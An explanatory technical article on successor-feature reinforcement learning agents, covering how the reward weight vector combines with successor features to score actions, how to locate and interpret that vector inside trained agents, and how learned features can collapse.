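# Reading the reward weight vector of a successor-feature agent

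## What the reward weight vector is

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns what to do from a numerical reward. A successor-feature agent is a reinforcement learning agent that scores each available action by multiplying two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding up the products (a dot product). The first list holds the agent's predictions of how many berries, coins or scratches will follow if it takes the action. The second list, called the reward weight vector and written w, holds a weight for each of those things and describes the current task.

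Most agents that learn values have no separate reward weight vector. They keep one number per action, which combines the predictions and the weights in a way that nobody can undo afterwards. A successor-feature agent keeps the weights separate, so someone who wants to know what the agent is pursuing might think to look at them.

### States, actions and values

The usual setting is a Markov decision process, for which Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the current textbook account. The agent is in some state, such as at a fork in a path, and takes an action, such as going left. The environment then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the old state and the action, and returns a reward, which is a single number. One such step is called a transition. A policy is a rule for picking an action in every state.

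The agent aims for a high return, which is the sum of future rewards, with later rewards counting for less. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less: the next reward counts in full, the one after it is multiplied by γ, and the one after that by γ². According to Murphy, the factor keeps the sum finite when the interaction never ends and favours reaching a goal sooner. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17.

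The action value Q(s, a) is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows a given policy from then on. An agent that knows these values can take the action with the highest one.

### From reward weights to action values

Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, start from one assumption about the reward:

r = φ·w

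Here r is the expected reward of a transition, and φ is the feature vector, a list of numbers that describe the transition. For example, the feature "picked up a berry" is 1 if that happened and 0 if it did not. The vector w has one weight per feature.

Barreto and colleagues call the assumption unrestrictive because φ can be anything. If one feature equals the reward itself, the formula fits every reward function exactly, but w would then have a 1 for that feature, and a reader would learn little from it. They also describe the opposite extreme, with a separate feature for every possible transition. The entries of w are then the rewards of those transitions, so w lists the entire reward function without summarizing it.

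In practice the features are usually chosen before the tasks, and then the assumption restricts which tasks w can describe. *A Case for Representation-Based Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, by Bagot, Mets and colleagues, gives a simple example. An environment contains red, green and blue boxes, and the agent's two features are the rewards for reaching the red box and the green box. No weighted sum of these features equals the reward for reaching the blue box. The agent still has a w when the task is to reach the blue box, but that w does not describe the task.

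If the assumption holds, the formula for action values follows in four lines. For a fixed policy, r₁, r₂ and r₃ are the rewards of the first three transitions after the agent takes action a in state s, and φ₁, φ₂ and φ₃ are the matching feature vectors. E is the expected value.

1. Q(s, a) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]. This is the definition of the action value.
2. Q(s, a) = E[φ₁·w + γφ₂·w + γ²φ₃·w + …]. Each reward gives way to its features times the weights.
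3. Q(s, a) = E[φ₁ + γφ₂ + γ²φ₃ + …]·w. The same w appears in every term and involves no chance, so it comes out of the sum and out of the expectation.
4. Q(s, a) = ψ(s, a)·w. The expectation that remains gets a name, the successor features ψ: for each feature, the discounted amount the agent can expect.

Line 3 is the main step, and it requires w to stay constant over the whole future the agent is evaluating. This condition fails for an animal that will stop being thirsty after its first drink. In their review *Predictive representations*, Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024) point out that constant weights become a problem in tasks where the agent should avoid something at one moment and approach it at another.

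The successor features also satisfy a Bellman equation, the recursive kind of equation that most methods for learning values rely on:

ψ(s, a) = E[φ₁ + γψ(s′, a′)]

where s′ is the next state and a′ is the action the policy picks there. In words, what the agent can expect from here is what happens on this step plus γ times what it can expect from the next one. The equation for ordinary action values has the same form, with the reward where φ₁ stands. So any method that learns values from rewards can learn ψ from features, and once somebody has fixed the features it needs no rewards to do so.

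Generalized policy improvement (GPI) evaluates every action under each of several stored policies, all with the current w, and takes the action with the highest value. *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning* (Dayan, 1993) introduced the older successor representation, which is the special case of successor features with one feature per state. In that case, ψ is a discounted count of future visits to each state and w is the reward of each state.

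### A fork in the path

Suppose an agent stands at a fork. Its features are berry, coin and scratch, in that order, and each is 1 on a transition where that event occurs and 0 otherwise. The discount factor is 0.9. The reward weight vector is w = (1, 1, −1), so a berry or a coin adds 1 to the reward and a scratch subtracts 1.

A thorny bush is on the left. The agent reaches it immediately, picks a berry and gets scratched, and nothing else follows, so ψ(left) = (1, 0, 1). On the right, the agent finds nothing for two steps and a coin on the third. We can calculate the coin entry by applying the Bellman equation backwards from the coin. The entry is 1 for the step that picks up the coin, 0.9 for the step before, and 0.81 at the fork, so ψ(right) = (0, 0.81, 0).

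Multiplying a weight by its successor feature gives that feature's contribution to the action's value. The table shows these contributions under the original weights and under w = (1, 1, 0), where scratches no longer matter.

| Weights and action | Berry | Coin | Scratch | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w = (1, 1, −1), left | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| w = (1, 1, −1), right | 0 | 0.81 | 0 | 0.81 |
| w = (1, 1, 0), left | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
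| w = (1, 1, 0), right | 0 | 0.81 | 0 | 0.81 |

Under the original weights, the agent goes right. Setting the scratch weight to zero makes it go left, although ψ is unchanged and the agent has learned nothing new about bushes or coins. Any scratch weight above −0.19 has the same effect. In the first row, going left has a value of 0, and we can see that this is because the berry and the scratch cancel. An agent that stored only one number per action could not distinguish this 0 from the value of an empty path.

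*Fast reinforcement learning through the composition of behaviours* (Barreto, Hou and colleagues, 2020) applies the same calculation to a commute. One route to the office has length 4 and passes a cafe with three-star coffee and five-star food. With weights of −1.5 on distance, 1 on coffee and 0 on food, the route is worth −3. When the agent is hungry, the food weight rises to 1 and the same route is worth 2. The agent can revalue the route immediately because it kept the food rating even when the weight on food was zero. A zero in w therefore means that a feature doesn't currently affect the route's value, though the agent may still predict that feature.

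In the fork, the agent has nothing left to decide after the first step, so ψ is the same for every policy. In a longer problem, ψ describes what will happen if the agent keeps following a particular policy, usually one it learned for an earlier task. Multiplying ψ by a new w gives the value of continuing to follow that policy. Carvalho and colleagues, discussing the successor representation, treat such values as a good first guess, to be improved as the policy adapts.

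With the features, environment and discount factor fixed, choosing a w is the same as choosing a task, which is how the 2016 paper defines a task. Barreto and colleagues proved a bound implying that nearby w's define similar tasks. Leaving aside approximation errors, a GPI agent falls short of the best possible value on a new task by at most the product of 2/(1 − γ), the length of the longest feature vector, and the distance from the new w to the nearest w for which the agent already has an optimal policy.

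The bound is loose. At the fork, its factors are 20, about 1.41 and 1, so it allows a shortfall of about 28, even though no action there is worth more than 1 and the GPI agent loses nothing. The distance would have to be below about 0.035 before the guarantee ruled anything out. The raw distance between two weight vectors therefore doesn't mean much, especially since, as Barreto and colleagues note, its meaning depends on the choice of features.

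### Taste, prices and availability

This algebra does not determine what a weight represents in the world. Barreto and colleagues suggested three quite different interpretations of w in a single paragraph.

The best known is taste. Water and food become more or less desirable as an animal becomes thirsty or hungry, and on this reading w "reflects the taste of the agent at any given point in time". Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Bases*, turn the idea into a model of animal learning. In their model the reward is a weighted sum of components such as food and water, the weights are the animal's current drives, and the animal learns a separate value for each component. (Treat each component as a feature and these separate values are successor features.)

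Millidge and colleagues' main behavioural evidence comes from earlier experiments in which rats learned to associate one lever with sugar juice and another with extremely unpleasant salt water. When the experimenters then put the rats into a state that mimics salt deprivation, which the rats had never experienced, they immediately went to the salt lever. An ordinary value learner would have avoided that lever until it had tasted the salt water again and found it rewarding. A learner with separate weights only needs its weight on salt to change from negative to positive. The result fits the taste reading well, though Millidge and colleagues list other proposed explanations, such as planning with a learned model of the environment.

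A second reading treats the weights as prices. An agent might make and sell several goods on a stable production line while their prices change. Each new price list is a new w. The arithmetic is the same as for the hungry animal, but the weights are now facts about a market, and the agent could copy them from a public price list. We learn nothing from them about the agent's tastes, except perhaps that it wants to make money.

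The experiments in the 2016 paper seem closer to the price list, even though Barreto and colleagues offer them as an illustration of shifting taste. In one, an agent moves through four rooms and picks up objects of three classes. The experimenters' program draws a random reward between −1 and 1 for each class and draws new ones every 20,000 transitions, for 250 tasks in a row. In another, a simulated robot arm has to reach one of 12 targets, and the agent receives a w with a 1 for the current target and a 0 for each of the others.

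A weight vector can express what an analyst wants to learn from the data rather than an agent's motives. *Near-Minimax-Optimal Rates for Asynchronous TD Learning with Markovian Data*, a theoretical paper from 2026, gives error guarantees for successor features that hold for many weight vectors at once, so an analyst can choose the weights after all the data are in.

In the last reading, which Barreto and colleagues suggest, the environment itself may be changing, so an entry of w indicates a feature's availability as well as its desirability. In the bush example, a berry might be worth 1 while half the bushes are bare this year. If the berry feature records "picked up a berry", its successor feature for going left drops to 0.5 and its weight stays at 1. If it records "reached a berry bush", the successor feature stays at 1 and the weight that fits the average reward is 0.5. Either way, the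 contribution is 0.5 and the agent makes the same choices.

But someone who finds a 0.5 in the vector, and knows only that the entry has to do with berries, cannot tell whether there is always a berry worth half as much as a coin, or a berry worth as much as a coin that is there half the time. The difference matters if the bushes fill up again, because the weight should then rise to 1 in the second case but stay at 0.5 in the first. A zero is even less informative, since it could mean that berries are worthless or that there are none. A negative entry still marks something the task penalizes, because a probability cannot be negative.

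The reason to put availability in w is presumably speed. The 2016 framework holds the environment's dynamics fixed and lets only w vary. An agent that tracks the berry supply in ψ has to relearn part of ψ whenever the supply changes. Tracking it in w means updating only one number, though that number becomes harder to interpret.

The vector is easier to read when features record events that actually happened, because ψ then represents how often each event occurs and w represents only its worth. *Leveraging Counterfactual Paths for Contrastive Explanations of POMDP Policies*, a 2024 paper on explaining an agent's plans to its users, relies on this separation. Its features include battery depletion and locating a target. Users can see how often each event will occur separately from its assigned value, and can adjust the value if they disagree with it.

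Later authors have mostly continued to describe w in terms of preference. Carvalho and colleagues call it "feature preferences for the current task", and Bagot and colleagues, who call it the task vector, write of "a notion of preference". *Robust Successor Features*, a 2026 paper, uses the more neutral "task weights". Calling the vector a preference does not settle whether it represents what an agent values.

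### Making a readout

A readout of the vector states what one agent's features are at a given time, what weight each has, and how much each contributes to the value of the agent's available actions. The weights alone don't determine these contributions. In the example, a coin and a berry have equal weights, but at the fork the coin contributes 0.81 and the berry 1 because the coin is further away.

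Making one takes several steps:

1. Find the vector that multiplies ψ when the agent scores its actions. Many agents also have a conditioning vector z, an input that selects which policy ψ describes. *Robust Successor Features* keeps z and w apart, while in *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling*, another 2026 paper, one vector does both jobs.
2. Work out what each feature records, including whether it marks an event or only an opportunity for one.
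3. Get the numbers, either from the agent's memory or, where nobody has stored them, by regression on observed rewards, and check how much of the reward φ·w fails to reproduce.
4. Make sure that the numbers belong to the current task and are not left over from the last one.
5. Multiply each weight by its successor feature for every available action, and add up the contributions.
6. Compare the action that comes out on top with the one the agent takes.

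The features of the agent at the fork record picking up a berry, picking up a coin and getting scratched, and their current weights are 1, 1 and −1. Going left is worth 0, because the berry and the scratch cancel, and going right is worth 0.81, all from the coin. The agent should therefore go right. If it goes left, an earlier step in the readout has gone wrong or the agent is not choosing by these values.

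## Finding the vector inside an agent

Several vectors in a trained agent's memory may have the right length to be the reward weight vector, w. The agent multiplies the successor features ψ by w when it picks an action. Names don't reliably identify w, because papers use the same term differently. "Task vector" means w in *Fast Task Inference with Variational Intrinsic Successor Features* (2019), but in *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* it means a vector that also selects the policy.

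A direct test is to overwrite the candidate vector with other numbers, leave the rest of the agent alone and see whether the action values change. The values are a better check than the action because they can change even when the action doesn't. At the fork, replacing the scratch weight of −1 with −0.5 raises the value of going left from 0 to 0.5, but the agent still goes right. If the values don't change, the candidate is not the reward weight vector.

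Agents get their weights in four main ways: the designer supplies them, the agent learns them for each task, a network produces them, or the agent receives them as an input that also selects the policy. A reader can misinterpret the weights in different ways depending on where they come from.

### Weights from the designer

The robot-arm task of Barreto and colleagues is the simplest case. Each of the 12 features measures how close the arm's tip is to one target (1 minus the distance), and w has a 1 for the current target. The environment supplies w, and the program skips the line that would otherwise adjust it to the observed rewards, so you can read the vector directly from the task settings.

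Because nothing adjusts w, this agent never uses the reward. It learns ψ from the features and picks actions with w. If a designer entered a 1 for target 7 while the environment rewarded reaching target 8, the agent would keep moving to target 7 however little reward it got. The vector would then describe what the agent pursues but not the task. Comparing φ·w with the reward on a few transitions exposes such a mistake. Recording the vector at the point of multiplication is also safer than copying it from the settings, in case some code in between changes it.

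### Weights learned for each task

In the four-room experiment from the same paper, the agent learns w from rewards. Its features, φ, record when it touches an object from each of three classes and when it reaches the goal. At the start of every task, the program sets w to small random numbers, and after each transition it adjusts w to reduce the gap between φ·w and the reward. A readout of w from the first moments of a task is therefore meaningless. In three tasks that Barreto and colleagues selected at random, the agent approximated the reward well after 200 of the 20,000 transitions.

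The bigger risk is reading an old vector. The program keeps the w of every earlier task, so by the last of the 250 tasks its memory contains 250 vectors of four numbers each. It also still uses the old ones. For example, if GPI selects the policy from task 12 using the current w, the program then refines the predictions for that policy. To do this, it determines what the policy would do next by multiplying ψ by the w of task 12.

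So an outdated w regularly multiplies ψ while the agent is running, and someone who searches the program for such products will find it. This w affects only how the predictions get updated. By this stage, the w of task 12 has in effect become a label for a policy. Tracing which product decides the agent's action shows which vector to read.

### Weights from a network

A network can also produce w from a description of the task. Barreto and colleagues pointed out that w could be a direct function of what the agent observes, so the agent might determine it before seeing any reward. For example, a sign at the fork might show a crossed-out berry, and a network trained on such signs could set the berry weight to 0 before the agent picked any berries. An observer could read w immediately, but until some rewards come in, it would be only the network's estimate based on the sign.

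Carvalho, Saraiva and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Behaviors with the Successor Features Keyboard*, built an agent of this kind for a simulated 3-D playroom. It trains on 32 tasks, each of which is to find one of eight objects or to place one object near another. One network (the encoder) turns the task description into w, another computes the features, and a third predicts ψ. All three learn together, so nobody chose the features by hand and the entries of w have no labels.

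On new tasks, which combine several training tasks, the agent multiplies ψ by a vector called the query instead of by the encoder's output. At every step, a separate network chooses which of the 32 training vectors to switch on, and the query is their sum. If the task is to place two objects, the query can favour first one object and then the other. Someone who read the encoder's output would see a vector that stays the same throughout the task and only helps determine the query.

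The query is the vector to read here, and a log has to record it at every step. It isn't strictly a reward weight vector, because the network that chooses it learns from the total reward that follows, and training doesn't require the product of φ and the query to match the reward at each step. The query shows what the agent is pursuing at the moment, which may differ from what the task rewards.

The program also keeps slowly updated copies of its networks to provide steadier targets for learning. The copied encoder outputs its own w, which lags behind the main encoder's, so a w read from this agent can be out of date even within a single task.

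Another trap is that the agent may have rescaled w. The Keyboard scales every w from its encoder to length 1. Carvalho and colleagues did this because a long w can magnify errors in ψ, and GPI worked less well without it. But scaling removes the size of the rewards, so (1, 1, −1) and (10, 10, −10) both become (0.58, 0.58, −0.58). This loss is small in the playroom, where every training task gives a reward of 1, and it doesn't change the ranking of actions under a given ψ, because every action value is scaled by the same factor.

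Rescaling distorts comparisons between tasks more. If the penalty for a scratch rises from 1 to 3, the rescaled vector becomes (0.30, 0.30, −0.90). The berry entry has fallen by almost half, although the reward for a berry hasn't changed. Computing the length of w on several tasks can reveal this rescaling. If the length is always 1, only the ratios between entries are meaningful until somebody restores the scale. A single observed reward can be enough to do so. If the reward for a berry is 1 and its entry is 0.58, the missing factor is about 1.7.

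Vectors from a network may also be hard to tell apart. The task vectors learned in the playroom pointed in similar directions. When Carvalho and colleagues let errors in the action values adjust the encoder, the vectors collapsed onto a single line. An agent trained this way could still perform perfectly on its training tasks. The problem appeared only when it had to use GPI to choose among its policies. Good performance is therefore weak evidence that w carries much information about the task.

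Finally, a network can output a good w that the agent doesn't use to choose actions. Ma, Wen and Bengio (2018), in *Universal Successor Representations for Transfer Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network to turn a picture of the goal into w by reducing the gap between φ·w and the reward. Their agent moves through a grid with 64 possible goals, and a separate policy network chooses its actions directly from the state and the goal. During training, w helps calculate how much better a step turned out than expected, and this number is used to adjust the policy network. After training, the agent would act exactly as before if someone filled w with zeros. By the overwriting test, then, w is not part of the action rule, though it may describe the task well.

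### One vector for the policy and one for the weights

The four-room agent needs a separate set of predictions for each old policy. Borsa, Barreto and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Successor Features Approximators*, replaced these sets with one network that takes a label for the policy as an input. The value of an action is then

Q(s, a, w, z) = ψ(s, a, z)·w

The conditioning vector z determines which policy the predictions describe, and w determines how much each predicted feature is worth. Using both, the agent can calculate how well the policy for one task would do on another.

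The two vectors look alike because the label for a policy is a weight vector for which that policy is optimal. As a z, the vector (0, 1, 0) stands for the policy that is best if only coins count. Many labels can stand for the same behaviour. At the fork, for example, if a berry and a coin each have weight 1, every scratch weight below −0.19 gives a label for going right.

Setting z equal to w gives the ordinary case, in which the agent follows the policy meant for its current task. A universal value function approximator (UVFA), which takes the task as an extra input and outputs a value, covers only this case. Many later successor-feature agents also use one vector for both z and w. In *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning from Low Quality Data* (2023), a regression on observed rewards produces z, and the policy takes the action with the highest ψ(s, a, z)·z. Reading z as w is fine in such an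 agent.

It goes wrong when the two differ. Suppose the agent is one step before the fork and its weights are w = (1, 1, −1). It considers walking on and then following either a berry policy with z = (1, 0, 0) or a coin policy with z = (0, 1, 0). With γ = 0.9, the predictions for walking on are 0.9 times the predictions at the fork.

| Policy | At the fork | ψ for walking on | Value using w | Value using z as the weights |
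|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berry, z = (1, 0, 0) | goes left | (0.9, 0, 0.9) | 0 | 0.9 |
| Coin, z = (0, 1, 0) | goes right | (0, 0.729, 0) | 0.729 | 0.729 |

GPI selects the coin policy, and the agent walks on and goes right. Someone who finds (0, 1, 0) in the network's input and mistakes it for w will report correctly that the agent is after coins, but wrongly that it ignores berries and doesn't mind scratches.

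The mistake is easy to miss because multiplying the coin policy's ψ by z gives the right value, 0.729. This policy leads only to a coin, and z and w happen to give coins the same weight. If somebody trimmed the thorns and the agent's predictions were updated to match, going left would be worth 1 and the agent would go left for the berry, but someone making this mistake would predict that it keeps going right. Multiplying the berry policy's ψ by its own z gives 0.9, which would make it the better choice, but the agent uses w and gets 0.

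You can tell w and z apart by overwriting each one and checking whether ψ changes. Overwriting w changes the action values but not ψ, while overwriting z changes ψ, at least wherever the new policy would behave differently. In the agent of Borsa and colleagues, z passes through several layers of the network, while w enters only at the end, in a multiplication with no adjustable parameters.

### How training samples z

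The network has to learn predictions for many policies, including ones that the agent never follows. Borsa and colleagues train it roughly as follows:

1. Pick a training task w and let the agent act on it, which yields a transition with features φ.
2. Draw a batch of vectors z. In the larger experiment there were 30, from a normal distribution centred on w.
3. For each z, find the action b that its policy would take in the next state s′, which is the one with the highest ψ(s′, b, z)·z.
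4. Move ψ(s, a, z) towards φ + γψ(s′, b, z).

In step 3, z serves as a set of weights, but only to work out what z's own policy would do. The current w doesn't appear in step 3 or 4. It affects training only through the experience the agent collects and the region from which the program draws z.

A small test problem shows how the extra policies help. A traveller wants coffee and food in varying proportions. The best cafe and the best restaurant can be reached immediately, but five places that serve both become available only after a search that carries a small penalty. The training tasks are "only coffee" and "only food". An agent with just the two policies for these tasks never searches, because each policy goes straight to the best place for its own task. Even with perfect predictions, the agent falls short of the best possible return on most mixed tasks. The universal approximator, which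 was also trained on random z's between the two tasks, quickly came close to that return.

The larger experiment took place in a simulated 3-D room with TVs, balls, hats and balloons, with one feature for collecting each kind of object. The agents trained on four tasks, each rewarding one kind. Borsa and colleagues then tested them on new weight vectors without further learning. Some of these vectors contained negative entries, so the agents had to avoid objects, which no training task had required. All the agents generalized quite well, but those using ψ(s, a, z)·w did considerably better than ordinary UVFAs.

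At test time, GPI over the four training vectors did better than setting z to the new w. Adding the new w to the four candidates sometimes made the agent worse, especially on tasks with negative rewards. Borsa and colleagues suspect errors in ψ for that z. The sampling odds support this, since a z drawn around the training task (1, 0, 0, 0) with a variance of 0.1 per entry has a second entry of −1 or lower only about once in 1,300 draws. When the researchers raised the variance to 0.5, which produces such a z about once in 13 draws, setting z to the new w worked almost as well as GPI over the training vectors.

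### Vectors outside the trained range

These results suggest that the vector given to the network as input has to lie in the trained range. When w and z are separate, only z enters the network. A z unlike those in training can make ψ wrong, and with it every contribution in the readout, but a negative or unusually large weight in w only changes the multiplication. When an agent uses one vector for both, the w that correctly describes a new task may be an input that the network was never trained on.

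Such agents usually train on vectors of length 1 drawn evenly from all directions. *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* shows why this often fails to prepare them for every direction. An agent's possible behaviours differ in only some of the directions that the features could describe, and when there are many features, a random task mostly points in directions where the behaviours don't differ. All policies then earn nearly the same return, and the agent learns little about which is better.

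The total amount of each feature that a policy accumulates varies across policies. For a random task vector of length 1, the expected variance of the returns is the sum of these variances divided by the number of features. If the sum stays the same, going from 50 features to 1,000 leaves a twentieth of the variance to learn from. In the experiments, agents trained on random directions came close to complete failure on two of three simulated robots with 750 or more features.

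The proposed remedy is to take the training tasks from recorded behaviour. The program cuts out a stretch of a recording, adds up its discounted features and rescales the sum to length 1, which gives the task vector that rewards that stretch most highly. It then fits a probability distribution to many such vectors and samples training tasks from it. Training on these tasks instead of random directions improved performance by 20% on average. Results were better in 13 of 15 comparisons and similar in the other two.

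For agents trained this way, a reader can rescale a newly estimated vector to length 1 and calculate its probability under the fitted distribution. A low probability suggests that ψ may be unreliable for that vector, but the task may still be feasible, because feasible behaviour that is rare in the recordings is also rare in the distribution. For agents trained on random directions, every direction is equally probable, so this calculation is useless and it is better to check how well the agent performs on similar tasks.

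A change in the environment can also take an agent out of range even when w is exactly right. *Robust Successor Features* adds two vectors to handle such changes, one describing how the current environment responds to actions and one describing the environment for which a policy was learned. Neither describes rewards, so w is still the vector to read.

The test was a small grid with a good exit, a bad exit and a penalty for each step, where the agent sometimes slipped sideways. The agents trained on four combinations of slipperiness and step penalty and were tested on 620. All agents received the true w, so none of the error came from w. A universal successor features approximator, which has no input for slipperiness, was most accurate near the average of its training conditions. Its action values were off by 0.131 on average, and it chose the best action in 86.7% of states. The agent with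 the extra vectors was off by 0.063 on average and chose the best action in 93.6% of states.

Another version, trained with a single step cost, had the least accurate action values of all. They were off by 0.263 on average, and the errors grew sharply as the step cost moved away from its training value. Yet this version chose the best action in 91.3% of states, more often than the universal approximator. An agent can therefore act correctly while the contributions in its readout are badly wrong. Checking those contributions requires running the policy and counting the features that follow.

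## Naming the features and reading signs and sizes

The reward weight vector w is a list of numbers such as (1, 1, −1). A reader can tell from the −1 that the task penalizes scratches only if they know that the third feature records scratches. How they can find out what a feature records depends on whether a designer wrote the features, the agent reuses the rewards of earlier tasks as features, or a network learned the features.

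### Hand-written features

The name of a hand-written feature can be ambiguous, so it is safer to read the code. A feature called "coin" might be 1 when the agent picks up a coin, or it might be the coin's value in cents. The code also shows what makes a feature increase. The robot-arm features of the 2016 paper rise as the arm gets closer to a target. If the designers had used the distance itself, the weight for the same task would have been negative.

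The drawback is that somebody has to foresee everything a later task might reward.

### Rewards of earlier tasks

In *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement*, Barreto, Borsa and colleagues (2018) used reward estimates as features instead of hand-written ones. Their agent first trains on several base tasks, and each feature is an estimate of the reward that a transition would earn in one of those tasks.

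This loses nothing if the base tasks are varied enough. Suppose some unknown features φ describe the environment, and each base task has its own weights on them.

1. Stack the weight vectors of the base tasks as the rows of a matrix W. The list of base rewards is then r = Wφ.
2. If W has as many linearly independent rows as there are features, we can solve for φ. The solution is φ = W⁺r, where W⁺ is the pseudoinverse of W.
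3. The reward of a new task is w·φ = w·W⁺r. This is a weighted sum of the base rewards, so they can serve as the features.

Each entry of ψ is then an ordinary action value, the return the policy would earn on one base task. Barreto and colleagues chose this design partly because learning φ and ψ together had proved unstable. Every change in φ shifts the prediction target for ψ, and ψ in turn affects which data the agent collects.

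The agent was tested in the kind of 3-D room that Borsa and colleagues used, with TVs, balls, hats and balloons. It saw only 84-by-84-pixel images from its own viewpoint. In each base task, one type of object was worth 1 and the others 0. On new tasks the agent only had to estimate w, and it behaved well almost immediately, even when some objects had negative rewards. The vector w is easy to read here. For example, (1, −1, 0, 0) means the agent should collect TVs and avoid balls.

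The weight vector is easy to read only because each base task rewards a single type. Barreto and colleagues also tried base tasks that pay 1 for one type and −0.1 for each of the others. With these features, the weights for a task that rewards only TVs are about (1.04, 0.13, 0.13, 0.13). The three small weights only cancel the −0.1 penalties. The right name for the first feature is therefore "reward of the first base task". Labelling the features "TV", "ball", "hat" and "balloon" would wrongly suggest that the agent mildly wants the other objects too.

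A third set of base tasks was linearly dependent. It rewarded TVs, balls, hats and balloons together, and TVs and balls together. This causes two problems for a reader:

- No feature separates hats from balloons. If a task pays 1 for a hat and −1 for a balloon, and both are equally common, the best-fitting weight on their shared feature is 0. The weight would also be 0 if neither mattered.
- The last feature is the sum of the first two, so (1, 1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 0, 1) and (5, 5, 0, −4) all describe the same task. The first entry means nothing without the second and fourth.

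The agent did worse with this set on some tasks, but the effect was generally small. An agent can therefore perform well even if nobody can interpret the individual entries of its w.

An agent can also have a readable w without a useful policy for the task. Barreto and colleagues point out that base tasks with only negative rewards could express the same set of tasks as base tasks with positive rewards. But standing still would be the best policy in all of the negative base tasks, so the agent would have a readable w for "collect TVs" and no policy for collecting anything.

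### Learned features

Base rewards can't express a task that rewards something new, such as reaching the blue box in the example from Bagot and colleagues. To address this, they let a network learn more general features, and they compared the two approaches on a simulated arm with two joints. The state is four numbers, the angle and angular speed of each joint. Each of the nine actions applies a torque of −1, 0 or 1 to each joint.

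Both agents trained on five tasks, each to reach a particular point. One agent used the five rewards as its features. The other used a network that learned 32 features by predicting the reward, reconstructing the current state and predicting the next state from them. The agent doesn't use the reconstruction or the next-state prediction to act, but training on these auxiliary tasks forces more information into the features.

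The agents then faced eight new points and eight speed tasks. The speed tasks covered every combination of maximizing, minimizing or ignoring the speed of each joint, except ignoring both. The two agents did about equally well on the new points, but only the agent with learned features did well on the speed tasks. The agent with reward features failed at them.

To see why, Bagot and colleagues trained a version with only eight features, φ0 to φ7, which performed about as well. They then named the features roughly like this:

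1. Start from a reference state, here with all four inputs at zero (the arm straight and at rest).
2. Vary one input over its range, keep the others fixed, and record all eight features, averaging over the actions.
3. Plot each feature against that input, and repeat for the other inputs.
4. Find the largest weights in w and look up the curves of their features.
5. Check that φ·w matches the actual reward along a trajectory.

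For the task of moving both joints fast, w had a large negative weight on φ0 and a large positive weight on φ6. The plots showed that φ0 falls as either joint speeds up and that φ6 rises with the speed of the first joint, so both weights reward moving fast. Without the plots, the negative weight would have looked like a penalty. The product φ·w also matched the reward well.

None of this worked without the auxiliary tasks. The features hardly changed with speed, no feature was an obvious choice to weight, and φ·w did not match the reward. This is unsurprising, because the training rewards depended only on the arm's position.

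The name "speed" is slightly misleading because the reward formula uses signed angular velocity. An agent that "minimizes speed" should therefore spin as fast as it can in the negative direction, not hold still.

The plots come from a single random seed, and another run could easily number the features differently or flip their signs. Varying one input at a time also misses features that respond to combinations, such as both joints moving together. Averaging over actions could hide a feature that records different things for different actions, since this network computes φ separately for each action. Bagot and colleagues checked for this and found that the features of the two most dissimilar actions differed by about 0.3 on average, on a scale from −1 to 1, which they considered mild.

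If an agent has only four inputs, someone can plot how each feature responds to each input. An agent that receives an image of 84 by 84 pixels has 7,056 inputs, and varying one pixel would reveal little. A better method is to change the scene, for example by adding a berry, and record which features respond.

### Collapsed features

A network can also learn features that carry no information about the state or action. Successor-feature training usually reduces the squared difference between ψ(s, a) and φ + γψ(s′, a′). If φ is fixed, the network reduces this error by making better predictions. But if it learns φ at the same time, it can also reduce the error by making φ easier to predict, and a constant φ is the easiest. With γ = 0.9, a network that outputs φ = 1 and ψ = 10 everywhere has zero error, because 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10.

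Chua, Ghosh and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Successor Features the Simple Way*, prove the more general result that the error is zero whenever φ is a constant c₁, ψ is a constant c₂, and c₁ = (1 − γ)c₂. They call this representation collapse and also observed it in a two-room maze. During training, the average cosine similarity between pairs of successor features approached 1, so the vectors all pointed in nearly the same direction.

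If the features collapse to the same vector on every transition, the individual entries of w can't be interpreted. For example, if φ is always (1, 1, 1) and the average reward is 0.2, every w whose entries add up to 0.2 fits equally well, including (0.2, 0, 0) and (5, −5, 0.2).

Chua and colleagues prevent it by replacing the usual loss with two others:

- The first compares the reward with φ·w and adjusts only w. A stop-gradient, which makes the program treat φ as a fixed number during this update, keeps the loss from changing the features.
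- The second is the ordinary Q-learning loss. It compares ψ·w with the reward plus γ times the best ψ·w in the next state, and it adjusts both ψ and φ.

Constant features don't minimize these losses, because rewards differ between transitions. But without the stop-gradient, a network can predict rewards fairly well when most are zero by shrinking all its features towards zero. The agent learned worse in a 3-D maze when the stop-gradient was removed. With it, the method matched or beat the alternatives in 2-D and 3-D mazes and on simulated running robots, learning from images in each case.

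This keeps the features informative but doesn't name them. The individual contributions also need checking, because the second loss depends on ψ only through ψ·w. At the fork, ψ(left) = (1, 0, 1) and ψ(left) = (0, 0, 0) both give a value of 0, so the loss is the same whether the agent predicts a berry and a scratch or nothing. Chua and colleagues argue that minimizing their losses also produces true successor features, and a decoder recovered the structure of the environment from their ψ with low error, but this ambiguity still seems a good reason to check.

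An older remedy is to make the network reconstruct the state from its features. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) describes a 2016 method that does this. Chua and colleagues found that reconstructing the state can impair learning of the task.

Collapse can be partial. In *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models*, Jajoo, Sikchi and colleagues (2026) studied agents that train without rewards and get a task vector only at test time. Their network learned to predict its own features for the next state. During training, the features of different states grew more alike without ever becoming constant, which reduced the range of rewards that φ·w could express. A penalty on overlapping features prevented this, even with a coefficient of 0.01.

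Two quick checks help here. First, the feature vectors of clearly different transitions, such as picking up a berry and getting scratched, should not be nearly parallel. Second, the reward residual, the part of the observed reward that φ·w does not reproduce, should be small. If the residual is large, w may describe a different task even if it looks sensible.

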